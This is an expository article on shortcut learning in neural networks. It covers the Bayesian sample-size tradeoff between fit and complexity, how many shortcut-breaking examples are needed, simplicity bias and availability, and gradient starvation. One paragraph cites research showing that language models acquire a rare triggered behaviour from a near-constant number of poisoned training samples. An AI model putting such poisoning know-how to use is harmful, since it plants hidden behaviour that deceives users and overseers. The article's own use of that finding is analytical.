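Some models have no separate minimum for the shortcut. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict a label, has a loss with a single valley. If it receives "background" and "bird" as two features and the bird adds any information, a solution that uses only the background can't be a minimum. As examples accumulate, the posterior will gradually shift weight to the bird. Neural networks have far more complicated losses, but a shortcut that one can describe in words may still lack its own minimum. In deep linear networks, which researchers can solve exactly, the long pauses during training happen near saddle points rather than local minima.

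Levine states Watanabe's theorem for a model that can reproduce the data source exactly, which a region of shortcuts can't do when there is a loss gap. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to each region separately. They also make the technical assumption that the difference in loss between two settings doesn't vary too much from example to example relative to its average.

### Does the formula work at realistic sample sizes?

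Watanabe's formula is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as n goes to infinity. The argument about shortcuts uses it at a finite n, where the neglected terms might still matter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that theory alone may not be able to resolve it, so they ran an experiment.

Their calculation, which included a constant for the prior, predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. They then drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, and sorted the samples by shape. The switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. This matches the prediction well, but the model had only 18 parameters and they already knew its best solutions. Below about 400 examples, the samples were harder to classify, and they were less sure that the formula applied.

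That prediction depended heavily on the constant. Without it, the same losses and values of λ would put the switch at about 445 examples. The constant comes from their prior, a bell curve centred on zero for each parameter, which makes large weights improbable. The hexagon needs larger weights than the pentagon, so the prior adds about 2.75 to the pentagon's log-odds before any data arrive. Chen and colleagues assume the prior contributes most to the constants, but they also say these terms are not well understood.

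In the example with Δλ = 10 and Δℓ = 0.02, a constant of 20 in the shortcut's favour would delay the switch from about 4,170 examples to about 5,290. The shortcut's lead peaks at about 52, so if the prior favours the intended solution by more than that, the shortcut is never ahead. Under a bell-curve prior like Chen and colleagues', a difference of 104 between the two solutions' sums of squared weights produces a constant of 52. In a network with millions of weights, a difference that large could easily arise by chance, and it could favour either solution.

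In an exact tie, a constant can only delay the simpler solution, but the delay can be very long. With a constant of 52 against it, the simpler solution pulls ahead after about 180 examples if the complexity gap Δλ is 10, but needs about 4 × 10²² if Δλ is 1. By the theorem, the simpler solution eventually wins, but when the gap is small, this may take more examples than are ever available in practice.

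### Solutions in between

Besides these two candidates, a network might learn a partial correction, such as using the bird's shape only when the background is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues derive a condition for a series of switches to occur in order: each switch must reduce the loss by less, per unit of added complexity, than the one before.

Suppose a partial correction requires 4 of the 10 units of extra complexity and closes 0.015 of the 0.02 loss gap. The learner would leave the pure shortcut at about 2,030 examples, much earlier than before. But it wouldn't adopt the full solution until about 11,190, because the remaining 6 units of complexity reduce the loss by only 0.005. If the same partial correction closed only 0.005 of the gap, the learner would skip it and switch directly to the full solution at about 4,170. So a good partial correction can make the learner abandon the pure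 shortcut sooner but reach the intended solution much later.

### A grammar chosen by the same tradeoff

The tradeoff between fit and simplicity also arises outside neural networks. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, used it to study how children learn that sentences are built from nested phrases. Linguists have often argued that children must be born expecting this, because they rarely hear the questions that would teach it, such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Perfors and colleagues cite an estimate that such questions make up fewer than 7 in every 10,000 sentences.

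Their ideal Bayesian learner could represent both linear and hierarchical grammars and had no built-in preference for either type. It favoured a hierarchical grammar after as little as a few hours of ordinary speech to children. That grammar also produced the correct form of the rare questions, even with no examples of them in the data, while the best linear grammars did not.

Corpus size matters here for the same reason that n matters above. Each new sentence adds to the penalty for a grammar that fits badly, but the penalty for the grammar's length stays the same. A crude, short grammar can therefore be the best choice for a small sample of speech and a poor choice for a large one.

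The result also shows why judging simplicity one rule at a time can mislead. Perfors and colleagues grant that "move the first auxiliary verb" looks simpler than a rule about main clauses, because it doesn't assume any hidden structure. But a learner has to account for the whole language, and nested phrases make the rest of the grammar so much more compact that the learner prefers the hierarchical version overall. If networks work similarly, the relevant λ is the one for everything the network does on its training data. A background detector may look simpler than a bird detector but save very little complexity in a network that has to recognize birds for other reasons.

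## How many shortcut-breaking examples does it take?

The critical sample size n* counts every training example, but nearly all of the shortcut's extra loss comes from the examples that break it. Someone adding images of cows on beaches to a dataset needs to know how many to collect. The formula for n* gives an answer once we know how much each of these images adds to the shortcut's loss.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the condition for n* in general terms and don't apply it to counts of exceptions, so the numbers below are a worked illustration, not a published result. These numbers depend on the assumptions that the complexity gap Δλ stays the same however rare the exceptions are and that n is large enough for the formula to hold.

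### From a sample size to a count

Suppose a fraction ε of the examples break the shortcut, and the intended solution predicts every label perfectly. A solution that sees only the background does best to hedge, giving probability 1 − ε to the label that the background suggests and ε to the other. Its average loss is then the binary entropy of ε:

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

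The first term is the loss on the exceptions. The second is the small loss on all the ordinary examples from being slightly less than certain. The intended solution has zero loss, so H(ε) is the whole loss gap, and the critical count k* follows from

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{H(\varepsilon)}, \qquad k^* = \varepsilon\, n^*$$

| Share of exceptions | Loss gap | n* for Δλ = 10 | k* for Δλ = 10 | k* for Δλ = 100 |
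|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 155 | 16 | 239 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 1,277 | 13 | 174 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 11,860 | 12 | 151 |

With Δλ = 10, the dataset has to grow nearly eightyfold as the exceptions become rarer, but the number of exceptions in it hardly changes.

This happens because two logarithms nearly cancel. The hedging shortcut incurs more loss on a rare exception than on a common one. Including the loss on ordinary examples, each exception adds about 3.3 nats when exceptions make up 10% of the data and 7.9 nats when they make up 0.1%. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.) But when exceptions are rarer, the dataset containing them is larger, which raises the complexity penalty, Δλ log n, from about 50 nats to about 94. Dividing the penalty by the loss per exception gives a k* of about 15 in the first case and 12 in the second. As exceptions get rarer still,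 k* approaches Δλ, though slowly for large gaps.

The result depends on the shortcut being able to adjust its confidence to how common exceptions are. Suppose instead that a limit on the size of the weights, for example, fixes both solutions' confidence at 88% for every answer. Each exception then adds 2 nats more to the shortcut's loss than to the intended solution's, however rare exceptions are. With Δλ = 10, the critical count becomes about 28, 42 and 55 for the same three shares, so it only doubles while the dataset grows nearly two-hundredfold.

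### How far to trust the count

The number of examples needed depends far more on the complexity gap than on the share of exceptions, and for most real tasks nobody knows the gap. With the roughly 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, the formula implies that a Bayesian learner would still prefer the background only if the gap, Δλ, were above about 112. That is small for a network with millions of parameters, so we can't tell from the formula whether 240 exceptions should have been enough.

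The counts also depend on the constants in the free energy. A constant of 20 nats in the shortcut's favour would raise the three counts for Δλ = 10 from 16, 13 and 12 to about 23, 17 and 15. The 10% row is the least reliable because its n* is only 155, perhaps too few examples for the formula to hold. It is also doubtful that Δλ stays constant, because changing the share of exceptions changes the data source, on which λ depends.

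With so few exceptions, chance also matters. If 0.1% of examples are exceptions, a sample of 11,860 contains about 12 on average, but 9 or 15 would not be unusual. The log-odds for the shortcut are about +20 with 9 exceptions and about −21 with 15. Two datasets of the same size from the same source could therefore make an ideal learner nearly certain of opposite rules.

A network could also memorise the exceptions instead of hedging, but an ideal learner would gain almost nothing by doing so. The hedging shortcut's total loss, n times H(ε), is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to pick which εn examples are the exceptions, so the description length of a list of them is about equal to that loss. Memorising may be easier or harder than this for a real network. If it is easy, it will take more exceptions to make the intended rule worthwhile.

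### Lovering's thresholds

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested how much evidence against a shortcut a network needs before it uses the intended feature. They expected this amount to depend on how easily the network can extract each feature from its input.

The experimenters measured each feature's extractability with a description length. They trained a classifier to detect the feature from a small block of labelled examples, recorded its log loss on the next block, then retrained it on all the examples so far and repeated this with longer and longer blocks. The description length is the sum of these losses, so it is low for a feature the classifier picks up quickly. Relative extractability is the shortcut's description length divided by the intended feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

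Lovering and colleagues' first task used sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. At first, each of the 200,000 training sequences had both the 2 and the intended feature, or neither. The researchers then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set with sequences that had the 2 but lacked the intended feature. They did this for each of four intended features.

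The easiest feature to learn was whether the number 1 appeared, which had a description length of about 290 bits, compared with 360 for the shortcut. The network made no errors when only 0.1% of the training examples broke the shortcut. The hardest feature was whether the first number equalled the last, with a description length of 398,000 bits. For this feature, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large portion of the training set contradicted it.

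The 0.1% rate amounts to 200 sequences. Adapted to this task, the formula implies that 200 exceptions would be enough for a complexity gap of up to about 120. The first-equals-last rule has to work for a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers, so its gap may well be larger. But Lovering and colleagues didn't measure λ, and a network trained by gradient descent might also get stuck for other reasons.

They then fine-tuned several language models, including BERT and T5, to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Each of the 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut, such as sentence length or the presence of a certain word. For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate of exceptions at which the model scored above 0.99 on a combined measure of precision and recall. This rate tended to fall as the relative extractability of the intended feature rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for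 BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Using the difference between the two description lengths instead of their ratio also worked, and is closer to the theory because Δλ is a difference.

When the intended feature was the easier of the two, models tended to learn it even with no exceptions in the training data, as the theory predicts for a negative Δλ. But Lovering and colleagues point out that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause.

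### Does the number of exceptions matter, or their share?

Lovering and colleagues varied the rate of exceptions within training sets of fixed size, so the number of exceptions and their share always changed together. The study's number task and language tasks can't be compared with each other either. A rate of 0.1% meant 200 examples in the number task but only about two in the language tasks, which started from 2,000 sentences, and the tasks also used different networks and features.

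In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and removed exceptions. MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that McCoy and colleagues used, has about 393,000 training pairs, of which 727 break the word-overlap shortcut. Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the pairs in which the first sentence didn't imply the second, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on the HANS diagnostic fell until most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop, so the small loss of data can't explain it.

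The number needed varies by pattern. In a second dataset, Quora Question Pairs, the task is to spot questions with the same meaning, and 247 of about 364,000 pairs use the same words to ask different things. On a test made of such pairs, BERT got 36% right, compared with 41% for the same network without pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each diagnostic test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on the reordered questions even with all 11,990 examples. These questions were longer than the HANS sentences and had more complex grammar, so a larger complexity gap may explain the difference, but Tu and colleagues didn't measure it.

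They also found that the number of passes through the data matters. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training set contained the same exceptions throughout. A Bayesian learner learns nothing from seeing an example again, so a critical number of exceptions can't explain this improvement.

One experiment seems at first to suggest that the share of shortcut-breaking examples is what matters. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s with an unlimited supply of fresh examples. In one version, the intended feature was the product of certain entries and the shortcut was the product of a smaller set of other entries. As the two features agreed more often, the time needed to learn the intended one barely changed until a threshold,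 then rose steeply. Even with 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

A nearly constant count of exceptions would also produce a steep rise like this, so the rise doesn't show that their share matters in itself. With Δλ = 10, the formula for n* gives about 77 examples when 25% are exceptions, 155 when 10% are, and 1,277 when only 1% are. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the threshold to the strength of the training signal from each feature. They also found that a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature still slowed learning considerably, which is hard to explain by a difference in complexity.

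Fresh data helps only if it includes some examples that break the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a simple linear shortcut inevitably dominates the more complex intended rule when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

The clearest evidence on whether the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from research on data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that language models of very different sizes learned a rare conditional behaviour from about the same number of examples, even when the largest had over 20 times as much other training data. This is only an analogy for shortcuts, because those models had to learn an extra behaviour for a rare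 cue, whereas a network leaving a shortcut has to replace a rule that works on most of its data.

### A study that measured both gaps

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity and loss of competing solutions, then used these measurements to predict when networks would switch from one solution to another. They coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green and asked a small network whether each digit was below 5. In their main example, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time.

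They measured the complexity of the colour solution by training networks on data in which colour was the only useful feature and computing a description length like Lovering's. They did the same for shape. They took each solution's loss from the original mixture of pictures. For each solution, they then added the description length to the total loss over N examples. The predicted switch from colour to shape is at the value of N where shape's sum falls below colour's.

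They then trained fresh networks on datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled the colours or the shapes among the test pictures and measured how far accuracy dropped. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on shape. The same share of pictures broke the shortcut in every dataset, so that share alone can't predict the switch.

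Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different feature complexities. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features around the switching point, while the theory compared solutions that use only one feature.

This is good evidence that fit and complexity trade off as the theory says, but it's weaker evidence for singular learning theory's particular measure of complexity. Urdshals and colleagues derived their link between description length and λ for a specially built code, whereas Marty and colleagues used a description length that depends on how many examples a network needs to learn a feature by gradient descent. A strong training signal would be enough to give a feature a short description by that measure. The prediction is also partly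 built in, because Marty and colleagues used the speed at which networks learn shape by itself to predict when networks would learn it in competition with colour. No published study appears to have measured λ for both a shortcut and the intended solution, then predicted the switch from those values.

In a second experiment by Marty and colleagues, shape predicted the label only 85% of the time and colour alone did not predict it. Each picture also had a watermark that indicated which colour went with which label, so a network that memorised 100 different watermark patterns could use colour to get every label right. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark as the dataset grew. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch. When the unwanted solution is more complex and more accurate than the intended one, adding data beyond a critical sample size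 does harm, contrary to the usual advice.

Neither experiment tests whether the critical count stays constant as exceptions become rarer. Such a test would have to vary the size of the dataset and the share of exceptions separately, and it would help distinguish two versions of the theory. In the compression account, each fully learned solution has a fixed description length. If the intended solution's description were 50 nats longer than the shortcut's, the critical count would fall from about 15 to 9 to 6 as the share of exceptions fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. With a complexity penalty that grows as log n, the count would fall from about 16 to 13 to 12 over the same range. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Marty and colleagues also allow partly learned solutions, whose description length increases as more data makes greater precision worthwhile.

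## Do neural networks learn shortcut features first?

On Waterbirds, networks come to rely on the background well before they rely on the bird. The usual explanation is that the background is "simpler", but papers use that word for several properties. One is the complexity of the rule that turns a feature into a label. Another is availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, which depends on factors such as size and contrast. Some papers also use it to include predictivity, how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data.

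In Waterbirds, the background is slightly less predictive than the bird and probably more available because of its size. It is much harder to say whether telling water from land also takes a less complex rule than telling waterbirds from landbirds. The distinction between availability and complexity matters because only complexity resembles the quantity in singular learning theory.

### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

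*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity in terms of a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces this boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all the positive examples lie above 0.1 and all the negative ones below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five separate bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

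Their main synthetic dataset has one single-cut feature and 49 five-band features. Each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled feature values among the test examples, as Marty and colleagues later did with colours and shapes. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the network's score (the area under its precision-recall curve) to 0.5, no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 together left the score at 1.0, so the network had ignored them.

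They got the same result with one five-band feature among many seven-band ones. They also stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of an automobile or a truck, and the network used only the digit. In another synthetic dataset, they made the single-cut feature ambiguous for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while the other features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the single-cut feature anyway.

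These effects are about as large as they can be, but it's not clear that complexity causes them. In a three-band feature, one class is in the middle band and the other is on both sides. If the outer bands are equally common, the feature has the same average value for both classes, so a network that is still close to a linear function, as networks often are early in training, can't use it to separate them. The single-cut feature provides a strong training signal from the first step. So the less complex feature is also the one that gradient descent can use immediately. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to five bands against seven, where complexity is a more plausible cause.

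The picture experiment is harder to interpret, because Shah and colleagues treated digits as the simple feature by analogy, without counting any pieces. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's reliance on such half-artificial datasets to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shuffling also measures what a network relies on after training, not what it learned first.

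### Features that differ only in strength

Hermann and colleagues varied how available two features were while keeping them equally complex. Each example starts as two hidden numbers. The sign of one, the intended feature, matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the other, the shortcut, matches it at most that often. To vary availability, they multiplied each number by an amplification factor, then added both into a list of 100 numbers along random directions. The features are equally complex because the best rule for either one alone is to check its sign.

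Some use of the shortcut is correct here, because both numbers carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured each network's "shortcut bias", which is how much more it relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, eight-layer networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

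Bias also depended on the architecture. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the intended feature, deeper networks were more biased. Networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones, which stayed relatively close to the optimum.

They also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. In a linear network, amplification doesn't affect how sensitive the result is to each feature. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), the favoured feature is the one with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ rises with predictivity. A 90% predictive feature has a μ of about 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has about 1.04, so by this formula a 24% advantage in amplification would be enough for the less predictive feature to be favoured. The proof gives the direction of the bias, but the 24% figure is unreliable because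 the proof replaces the ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation, and the two features' sensitivities only start to differ at the ninth derivative.

The image network was still biased towards the larger object even when that object covered four times as many pixels as the intended one and was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. None of these edits changed how often the background matched the bird, so a change in predictivity can't explain the improvement.

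Availability could be as circular an explanation as "ease", but an earlier study by Hermann and Lampinen offers a way to avoid the circularity. As Hermann and colleagues describe that study, when two features were equally predictive, networks typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network.

### Setting complexity and correlation separately

Qiu and colleagues use Boolean tasks on strings of +1s and −1s, in which the experimenter can choose both the shortcut's complexity and how often it agrees with the label. In a typical version, the label is the product of 10 particular entries and the shortcut is the product of 4 others. Knowing only some of the entries in a product gives no information about the result, so a longer product is harder to learn. The two products agree on each sampled string with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5 the shortcut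 is useless, and at *q* = 1 it predicts the label perfectly.

The researchers measured how long a two-layer network took to learn the intended feature almost perfectly. Simpler shortcuts and higher values of *q* generally increased this time. They also describe two separate effects mathematically.

The first effect is present when training starts. The initial gradient, or slope of the loss, gets much weaker as a product gets longer. For strings of 21 entries, their formula gives a 4-entry shortcut with *q* = 0.9 an initial signal about 16 times as strong as that of a 10-entry intended feature. The network then learns the shortcut and makes predictions with a confidence that matches how often the shortcut is right.

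The second effect starts once the network has done this. The shortcut now gets most examples nearly right, so they produce little gradient. The exceptions each produce a large one, but there are few of them. The combined signal for the intended feature is 4*q*(1 − *q*) times what it would be without the correlation:

| Shortcut agrees with the label | Remaining signal for the intended feature | Slowdown |
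|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | none |
| 80% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 4% | 25 times |

This is a mild case of gradient starvation, since the signal shrinks but doesn't disappear. It also helps explain why learning slows sharply only when *q* passes a threshold of roughly 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold may also be the point where the shortcut's initial gradient overtakes the intended feature's. But their formula puts that point at about *q* = 0.52 in the example above, so the second effect looks like the better explanation. The calculation assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut perfectly while the rest has learned nothing, which real training only approximates.

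The assumption of two parts has some support. In the Boolean tasks, one group of hidden units responded to the shortcut's entries, and another gradually came to respond to the intended ones. The shortcut units mostly stayed the same even after the network had learned the intended feature. A network trained on Waterbirds images showed a similar split. Refitting only its last layer, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, produced a bird version that relied on 135 units and a background version that relied on 72, with only 6 in common.

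So a network can learn the intended feature without unlearning the shortcut. When *q* was about 0.6, the shortcut faded from the network as training continued, but when *q* was high, it stayed, even with a penalty on large weights.

### When the early output depends almost only on the shortcut

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove two results about the start of training. They model each example as the sum of an intended feature, a shortcut feature and random noise, and train a wide two-layer network on labels of +1 and −1. Early on, such a network behaves almost like a linear model.

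Their first theorem covers the first training steps, when each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to time. The intended feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to that feature's squared size. With balanced classes, the shortcut's contribution grows at a rate proportional to the shortcut's squared size times 2*q* − 1, the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

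The second theorem applies somewhat later, once the nearly linear model has converged. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio R, which is the spread of the feature's noise divided by the feature's size. For examples on which the shortcut works, the intended feature's contribution to the output is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{shortcut}}}{R_{\text{intended}}} + \text{small terms}$$

If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the intended feature's, the intended feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should be near 1 or −1, so the shortcut has to supply nearly all the rest.

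Yang and colleagues sometimes say the shortcut only needs to have the lower ratio, but that isn't enough to make the bound informative. If the two ratios are equal, the bound allows a contribution of up to 1.41, which rules out nothing. The theorem also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share like the 5% in Waterbirds. Still, the prediction matches their experiment on coloured digits, where the network's output depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the data.

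The "simple" feature in this theorem is the less noisy one, although the title uses the term "simplicity bias". Both features are single directions in the input, so they are equally complex by Shah's measure.

A later analysis arrives at nearly the same starting condition. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that the shortcut dominates early training when

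$$(2q-1)\times \text{shortcut strength} > \text{intended strength}$$

While this lasts, the network is on average wrong about the exceptions, and its loss on them is higher than if it guessed. A shortcut that works 95% of the time needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature to take the lead, while one that works 60% of the time needs to be five times as strong. "Strength" is deliberately left undefined here. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues it corresponds to a feature's squared size, and in the Boolean tasks to the initial gradient. Complexity affects which feature leads only if it makes a feature weaker, as it does for products of many entries.

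Fazla and Hashemi also split Waterbirds pictures into bird and background, then tracked a network's response to each part during training. For landbirds on land, the response to the background settled much faster than the response to the bird. This is fairly direct evidence that the network learns the background first, at least on pictures where the bird and background indicate the same label.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), treats the training examples as players that each push the network towards one feature or the other. In their analysis, networks first learn the features that explain more of the variance in the data, which is again closer to strength than to complexity. They also conclude that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the intended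 feature.

Their experiments on coloured digits agree in part. The network learned colour quickly and digit shape later, and smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. Adding random noise to the pictures increased the bias, although the noise contained no information about the label. A purely Bayesian account has trouble explaining the batch-size result, since the posterior doesn't depend on batch size. But the theory assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist, so it can't explain where they come from.

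Li and colleagues' formal definition of a shortcut is also very broad. They prove that, under this definition, any network with accuracy between 0% and 100% has at least one shortcut feature, so the definition is not a useful test of whether networks learn shortcuts first.

### Learning both at once

The clearest exception to "shortcut first" is the second kind of Boolean task that Qiu and colleagues used, the "staircase" task. Its label depends on a sum of products, each with one more entry than the last: the first entry, the first times the second, the first three multiplied together, and so on. A network can learn the single entry first and build on it. The shortcut is a staircase of 7 steps and the intended feature one of 14, but the lowest step is equally easy in both. Networks learned the two features concurrently, with no period in which they had learned only the shortcut.

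Qiu and colleagues argue that the staircase task is closer to real data than the product task, because many real features have easy parts that help with learning the harder ones, and because its learning curves look more like those from real data. Widely used test datasets such as Waterbirds and coloured digits behave more like the product task. The researchers think this is because those datasets have unusually easy shortcuts, which make a clean order of learning look more general than it is.

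To check this, they made a harder picture dataset in which the intended feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was truck or automobile. The shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Methods that use a network's behaviour early in training to pick out the exceptions did badly on this dataset, as they would if the network was learning both features together. The shortcut still did considerable damage, so a shortcut can harm a network without being learned first. The correlation between the network's answers and the intended feature was about 0.38, compared with 0.70 when the shortcut was uninformative.

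A network can also rely partly on a shortcut, even late in training, without being in a pure shortcut phase or a pure intended-feature phase. Suppose that the part of the network that uses the intended feature gives the right answer 95% confidence, and that the shortcut works for 90% of examples. By the loss formula in Qiu and colleagues, the loss is lowest if the network keeps using the shortcut too, which raises its confidence to 98% where the shortcut works and lowers it to 86% where the shortcut fails. The best amount of shortcut falls to zero only as the intended part approaches complete certainty.

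Most Waterbirds experiments start with a network that has already been trained on a large collection of other photographs. Qiu and colleagues point out that such networks often represent the intended feature very well before training on the new task. In those experiments, the network already represents both birds and backgrounds, and it starts by using the background rather than by learning about it first.

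### Whether λ explains the order

None of these studies appears to have measured the local learning coefficient. Shah and colleagues ran their experiments three years before Lau and colleagues published their method for estimating it. Qiu and colleagues use λ for a different quantity, written here as *q*.

We can still work out how λ should behave in one case. Hermann and colleagues multiplied a feature by as much as 64, which a network can undo exactly by dividing the matching first-layer weights by the same factor. This is a reversible relabelling of the parameters, so it doesn't change λ. The intended feature and the shortcut also enter the network in the same way, so the complexity gap Δλ between using one and using the other should be zero. Yet amplification had a large effect on which one the networks used, so something other than a difference in λ caused that preference.

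A Bayesian learner could still prefer the amplified feature. The weaker feature needs larger weights, which the prior may make improbable. If this explanation is right, the preference for a less predictive shortcut should disappear with enough data, because the prior's influence doesn't grow with the number of examples. All the runs on hidden numbers used 3,200 training examples, so they don't test this.

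The products and the bands are more promising for the theory, because a rule with more parts probably has a higher λ. But in most of these tasks the simpler feature also has the stronger early signal, so both explanations predict the same order. An experiment could separate the two explanations by amplifying the five-band features in Shah's dataset and shrinking the single-cut one. This would leave λ unchanged but make the complex features easier for gradient descent to find. If networks then switched to the five-band features, signal strength would be the better explanation, and if they kept using the single cut, complexity would be.

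## How can an early-learned feature stop others from being learned?

A network that has learned one feature could often still gain from learning others, but the first feature can cut off the training signal needed to learn them. This is called gradient starvation, and it comes from cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

With two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1 and let the network output a single number f(x). The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is

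$$\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m}) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The size of this slope is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, and it is a factor in the gradient of every weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore changes all the weights very little, no matter which feature made the network confident.

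### Two features in a logistic model

Suppose every training example contains two features that always indicate the right label, one with strength 4 and one with strength 1. For a label y, the inputs are 4y and y, so the margin is 4w₁ + w₂. If p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 adds 0.8p to the strong feature's weight w₁ and 0.2p to the weak feature's weight w₂ at each step. Both weights start at zero.

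| Step | Gradient for the weak feature | Its weight after the step | Margin after the step | Gradient if it were the only feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.70 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.131 | 2.23 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 2.56 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.165 | 2.80 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.176 | 3.00 | 0.408 |

By the fifth step, the weak feature's gradient has fallen to about a ninth of its initial value. If the weak feature were the only one, its gradient would have fallen by less than a fifth. After 100 steps, its weight is about 0.34, compared with the 2.9 it would have reached alone. On an example with only the weak feature, the model then gives the right label a probability of 59% instead of 95%.

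Starvation accounts for only part of the imbalance. The strong feature's weight grows four times as fast from the first step because its input is larger, and that would happen under other losses too. Starvation is the extra slowdown in learning the weak feature, compared with training on that feature alone. The weak feature's weight never stops growing, but it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it would take nearly 10²¹ steps to reach 2.9.

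If the strong feature pointed to the wrong label on some new example, the model after 100 steps would be 99% confident in that label, and that example's gradient would be about 340 times as large as an ordinary one's. Starvation is therefore worst in an exact tie, where no such examples exist.

### From rare features to weak ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they studied how a feature's frequency affects learning. In their setting, every example of one class contains a first feature, only a fraction also contain a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, they proved that the log-odds the network gives to the second feature alone are at most that fraction times the log-odds it gives to the first alone.

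For example, suppose the second feature occurs in a tenth of the class. When the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the first feature, it can be at most 72% confident about an example with only the second, although that feature is just as conclusive. The bound loosens as training continues, but the network would have to reduce its error probability on the first feature to about 10⁻²⁰ before it could be 99% confident about the second. So the theorem describes very slow learning, which is partly due to the rare feature getting fewer updates.

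Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs. A network trained on these classified 100% of similarly altered test pictures correctly, but only 43.2% of the originals. This is good evidence that the network relied on brightness, but much weaker evidence for starvation, because almost any explanation of shortcuts would predict the same result.

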